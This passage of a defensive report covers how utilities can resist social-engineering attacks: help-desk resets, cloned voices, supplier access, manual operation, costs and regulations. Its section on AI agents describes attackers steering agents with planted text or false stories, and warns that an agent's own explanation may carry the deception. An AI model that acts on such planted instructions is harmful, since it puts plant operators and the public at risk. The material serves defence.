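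Each step has a weakness. Scattered Spider has persuaded phone companies to transfer employees' numbers, which would defeat the call back. The manager may approve without thinking, and the 12 hours help only if somebody reads the notice. Agents may also skip steps, as Clorox says its contractor's agents did, so the software should withhold the reset until they have recorded every step.

There seems to be no published trial comparing help-desk procedures, so the case for this one rests on how past attacks worked. Official advice also gives little detail. After the 2025 attacks on British retailers, Ellison and Whitehouse, writing for the NCSC in *Incidents impacting retailers*, urged organisations to review how help desks check the identity of staff before resetting passwords, especially for privileged accounts, but did not specify a procedure.

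### Checking instructions

Control rooms can apply the same principle to requests for action. A second person's approval suits steps that are rare, potentially harmful and seldom urgent, such as disabling an alarm or loading a new program into a controller. Requiring it for routine changes would be a nuisance, and operators would soon approve them by habit.

How much protection a two-person approval rule gives depends on whether the second person really checks the request. Suppose each of two operators would accept a false request 20 per cent of the time. If they judge it independently, both accept it 4 per cent of the time. If the second follows the first in half of all cases, the figure rises to 12 per cent. The second operator should therefore look at separate evidence, such as a hand test of the water, instead of a colleague's summary of what the caller said.

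An unusual instruction also needs confirmation through a separate channel. If a supposed dispatcher orders a substation disconnected, the operator can ring the dispatch centre on its usual line. The channel has to be outside the attacker's reach, which may rule out the office chat system. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider's members often search a victim's Slack, Teams and email for signs that staff have noticed them, and frequently join the calls where staff discuss how to remove them. A printed list of numbers and a few phones or radios that don't depend on the office network would be safer.

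Physical limits don't depend on anyone's judgement. If a chlorine pump can't add a dangerous amount of chlorine to the water even at full speed, a deceived operator can't make it do so. An engineer has to allow for this when choosing the pump. Setting the same limit only in software is weaker, because attackers have altered such software before.

### Networks, suppliers and new staff

Separating the office network from OT limits what an attacker can do with access obtained by deceiving an office worker. In the earlier invented example, a caller had a 40 per cent chance of obtaining a login, and the login gave a 25 per cent chance of interrupting the water supply, so the overall chance was 10 per cent. Training that halved the caller's success would reduce the overall chance to 5 per cent. If staff remained as easy to deceive but better separation cut the chance after login from 25 to 5 per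 cent, the overall chance would fall to 2 per cent.

A connection can defeat the separation between office and plant networks, as the Ukrainian distributors' VPNs and the Polish grid operator's mobile network show. A utility could test the separation by disconnecting the office network on a planned day and checking whether the plant still runs. The test would also show whether managers could keep the service going during an attack on the office network, which Colonial's managers felt they could not do.

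Suppliers need access through the barrier, but that access doesn't have to stay open. The operator can keep remote access switched off, open it for a named technician and an agreed job, watch and record the session, and close it afterwards. A caller posing as the supplier would then need the control room's help as well as a login. Watching the session is a weaker safeguard when the operator doesn't understand what the technician is doing, which may well happen because utilities often call suppliers for knowledge their own staff lack.

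Remote-support programs need similar limits. The FBI and CISA list about a dozen legitimate tools that Scattered Spider has misused, including TeamViewer and AnyDesk. The agencies recommend allowing only approved remote-access programs to run, and only through the organisation's own network. An employee who believed the fake IT worker on Teams then couldn't start the attacker's program. This wouldn't help if the attacker used a tool the company had already approved.

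An employer needs to know that an applicant's identity is real and belongs to the applicant, which KnowBe4's background check didn't establish. Meeting the applicant in person and checking original documents before handing over a laptop would make this deception much harder. A remote worker's travel might cost several hundred dollars, which is little compared with the harm an impostor could do with four months of access to control programs. The meeting wouldn't stop an applicant who showed their own passport but had agreed to work for someone else, so new staff should also begin with access only to what their first tasks require.

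### Limits on AI agents

Like an employee, an AI agent needs limits because an attacker may persuade it with a false story or planted text. Instructions to be careful are a weak safeguard, because the agent may follow the attacker's text instead. It is safer to restrict what the agent's login can do and to enforce the limits outside the AI, as the gateway in Boots's experiment did.

In 2025 Meta published a rule of thumb for such restrictions. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading material that an outsider could have written, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The water plant's adviser reads suppliers' notices and plant data, so under this rule it shouldn't be able to change a set point by itself. An agent that adjusts pumps could work from sensor readings, with no access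 to email or documents. False readings could still mislead it, and the rule doesn't address that risk well.

If a person has to approve the agent's actions, the approval screen should show the exact command and the original readings, because the agent's explanation may contain the deception. An AI help-desk agent should have to follow the same reset procedure as a human one, and separate software should enforce it. An attacker could then talk the agent into requesting a reset but not into completing one.

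These limits have drawbacks. An agent that must wait for approval saves less work, and a reviewer who sees 200 sensible requests a day may stop reading them. Nobody has yet published evidence from a working utility on how well the limits work.

### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation is the last safeguard, because it works whether the attacker deceived a person, an AI system or nobody. It restored power in Ukraine within hours and kept most of the water utilities attacked in July 2026 running.

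Manual operation requires enough staff who know how to do it. Suppose the town's water plant has six pumping stations and an attack disables their remote controls. Keeping one person at each station around the clock takes 18 eight-hour shifts a day. If the plant has 12 qualified operators and each works one shift, six shifts remain empty. Managers would have to decide in advance which stations could run unattended, perhaps with someone driving between them. A rehearsal would reveal staff shortages, as well as seized valves and missing keys.

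The plant must also be able to restore its computers. The FBI and CISA recommend keeping backups offline and testing them at least once a year. For OT, the backups should include the controllers' programs, which the smaller Polish heat plant reloaded within hours of the attack.

### A cloned voice calls the help desk

Suppose an attacker has cloned a plant engineer's voice from a recorded conference talk and calls the help desk on a stormy Saturday evening. Posing as the engineer, the attacker claims to have dropped both phone and key into a tank, says a chlorine pump is failing, and asks for an immediate reset of the remote-access login. The help desk agent has worked with the engineer for years and recognises the voice.

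| Layer | What happens | What the attacker would need to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar voice | The agent believes the caller | Nothing more |
| Call back | The real engineer answers at home and denies calling | Control of the engineer's phone number |
| Second approver | The duty manager asks why the engineer can't drive in | A manager who approves without asking |
| Notice and 12-hour wait | The engineer and the control room both receive a warning | Nobody reading it until morning |
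| Remote-access gateway | The new login works, but the way into OT is closed | An operator who opens it |
| Supervised session | The operator watches each command | An operator who misunderstands the commands |
| Equipment limits | The pump can't deliver a dangerous dose, and the controllers refuse new programs | Someone at the plant to change a switch |
| Hand test and manual control | Staff find the wrong chlorine level and take over | Staff who trust the display and skip the test |

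The attack most likely ends at the callback, a minute or two after it began, even though the voice was perfect and the agent never doubted it. At a plant without a callback procedure, the agent would have granted the reset, and the attacker's next obstacle would have been the gateway.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the call back fails 5 per cent of the time, the manager wrongly approves the reset 20 per cent of the time, and the notice goes unread 30 per cent of the time. If these failures are independent, the attacker gets past all three checks in 0.3 per cent of attempts. But an attacker who has taken over the engineer's number will also receive any notice sent to it. If no other notice is sent, the third check fails whenever the first does, and the attacker's chance of success rises to 1 per cent. Sending a copy to the control room costs nothing and keeps the checks separate.

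An attacker might give up on the help desk and ring the control room to ask the operator to change the dose. The reset procedure doesn't protect against that call, but the operator would have to confirm the instruction separately, and the equipment limits and the hand test would still apply.

### Delay and expense

A real engineer who had lost a phone and key during a storm would face the same 12-hour wait while the pump was failing. An impostor would also ask for an emergency exception, so the exception should depend on something a caller can't fake by phone. The plant could keep a spare key in a safe that two people on site must open together. Someone at the plant could then do the work, or the engineer could drive in. Where the site is hours away, the utility may have to accept either a slower response or more risk.

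A doctor locked out of patients' records can't wait for a manager's approval, so hospitals can apply the long delay only to administrators' accounts. Clinical staff can instead identify themselves in person at a desk in the building.

Most of the login safeguards are cheap. At about $30 each, two keys for each of the water plant's 40 employees would cost $2,400. If the plant handled 60 resets a year at 20 minutes each, the procedure would take 20 hours of staff time, worth about $700 at the average American wage. Separating networks, supervising suppliers and rehearsing manual control cost far more, and most of that cost is skilled labor.

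The nearest official estimate is for new American rules on less critical parts of the power grid. PolicyRisk's *FERC Bolsters Cyber Defenses for Low-Impact Power Grids* gives the regulator's figures for 406 small organisations. Each would spend about $19,000 once on the controls and $14,938 on paperwork over three years, so paperwork would make up 44 per cent of the total.

A water system with one or two employees may have no second person to approve anything. It could arrange for a neighbouring utility or the county to make the confirming call. It could also refuse all resets by phone, which is practical if everyone who needs one works in the same building.

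### What the rules require

Regulators have begun to demand several of these safeguards, but they have paid much less attention to the help desk.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Measures that bear on deception |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP standards, more critical grid systems | In force | Staff training, identity checks, MFA for remote access |
| NERC CIP standards, low-impact grid systems | Supplier rules in force, further login rules due in 2029 | Security reminders, power to cut off suppliers |
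| EU's NIS2 directive | In force, with national laws that often came late | Training, staff security, access control, MFA where appropriate |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still before Parliament | Wider duties to report incidents and warn customers |
| Joint advisory on Scattered Spider | Advice only | Phishing-resistant login, control of remote tools, training |

None of them specifies how a help desk must verify a caller. NIST's account recovery rules come closest, but no law requires a water utility to follow them.

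In the United States, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for the larger power grid. NERC writes them and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards sort computer systems by how much harm their loss could cause, and the lowest tier, "low impact", contains most systems and has the fewest requirements. Operators of systems in the higher tiers must train staff, confirm new workers' identities, check their criminal records and use MFA for remote access, though the MFA need not be phishing-resistant.

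Rules in force since 1 April 2026 require operators of low-impact systems to be able to switch off suppliers' remote access and detect malicious traffic through it, according to Utility Dive. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) goes further by requiring operators to authenticate all remote users, protect those users' login details in transit and look for malicious traffic from any source. Folkerth (2026) explains in *The Lighthouse* that these additional requirements take effect only on 1 July 2029.

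Two members of the public objected that intruders would be detected under the new standard but no one would have to respond quickly, and one of them wanted network separation to be mandatory. FERC declined to add either requirement, noting that operators must already have response plans. In July, MFA for remote access to low-impact systems was still only a recommendation for a future standard, according to a presentation by Texas RE (2026), one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability.

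The tiers can also understate what one deceived person could do. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's summary of an October report by FERC staff, describes outside companies that each controlled several operators' generators from a single point. Together the generators met the criteria for the middle tier, but each operator had rated its own system as low impact. A caller who deceived one such company might reach all the generators it controlled. The auditors also found that AI tools were increasingly embedded in networks covered by the standards. Operators generally controlled these tools but differed in how they managed their access.

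Another standard deals with intruders who have already got in. MRO (2026), another regional body, notes that in June 2025 FERC approved a requirement to monitor traffic inside the protected control network. FERC also ordered that the requirement be extended to the systems that control access from outside, where a fraudulently reset login might leave its first traces. It approved a revised standard in August 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*.

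None of this applies to the town's water plant, because the CIP standards cover only the power grid. A 2018 federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to electronic systems, and to prepare emergency plans, but it doesn't specify how to protect logins.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers far more sectors, including energy, transport, health and drinking water. It requires organisations to train staff and to manage risk in their supply chains, staffing and access to systems. "Where appropriate", they must also use MFA and secured voice, video and text communications. Managers must take training too. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a help desk which resets passwords for any caller breaches these duties, but the directive leaves the method to the operator. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 employees or more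 than €10 million in turnover, so a plant with 40 staff might be exempt. Governments had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 countries that they had not fully done so.

Britain still relies on regulations from 2018, which require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to amend them and widen their scope (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Even if the bill passes this year, most of its effects are unlikely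 before about 2028, according to an estimate by ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

The bill would extend regulation to companies that manage other organisations' IT, which could include some outsourced help desks. Regulated organisations would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and follow up with a fuller report within 72. An intrusion could count as a serious incident even if it hadn't yet interrupted a service, so they might have to report a fraudulent reset that gave someone access to a control network. In October the government also proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

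IT providers and data centres would also have to warn affected customers. Business Quarter points out that a genuine warning may contain the same requests as a phishing message, such as to change a password or review an account. In a survey for the email company Exclaimer, 46 per cent of 1,000 British adults said they had questioned whether a message was genuine. A utility that receives such a warning should ring the provider on a number it already has, and it would help if providers agreed on that number with their customers in advance.
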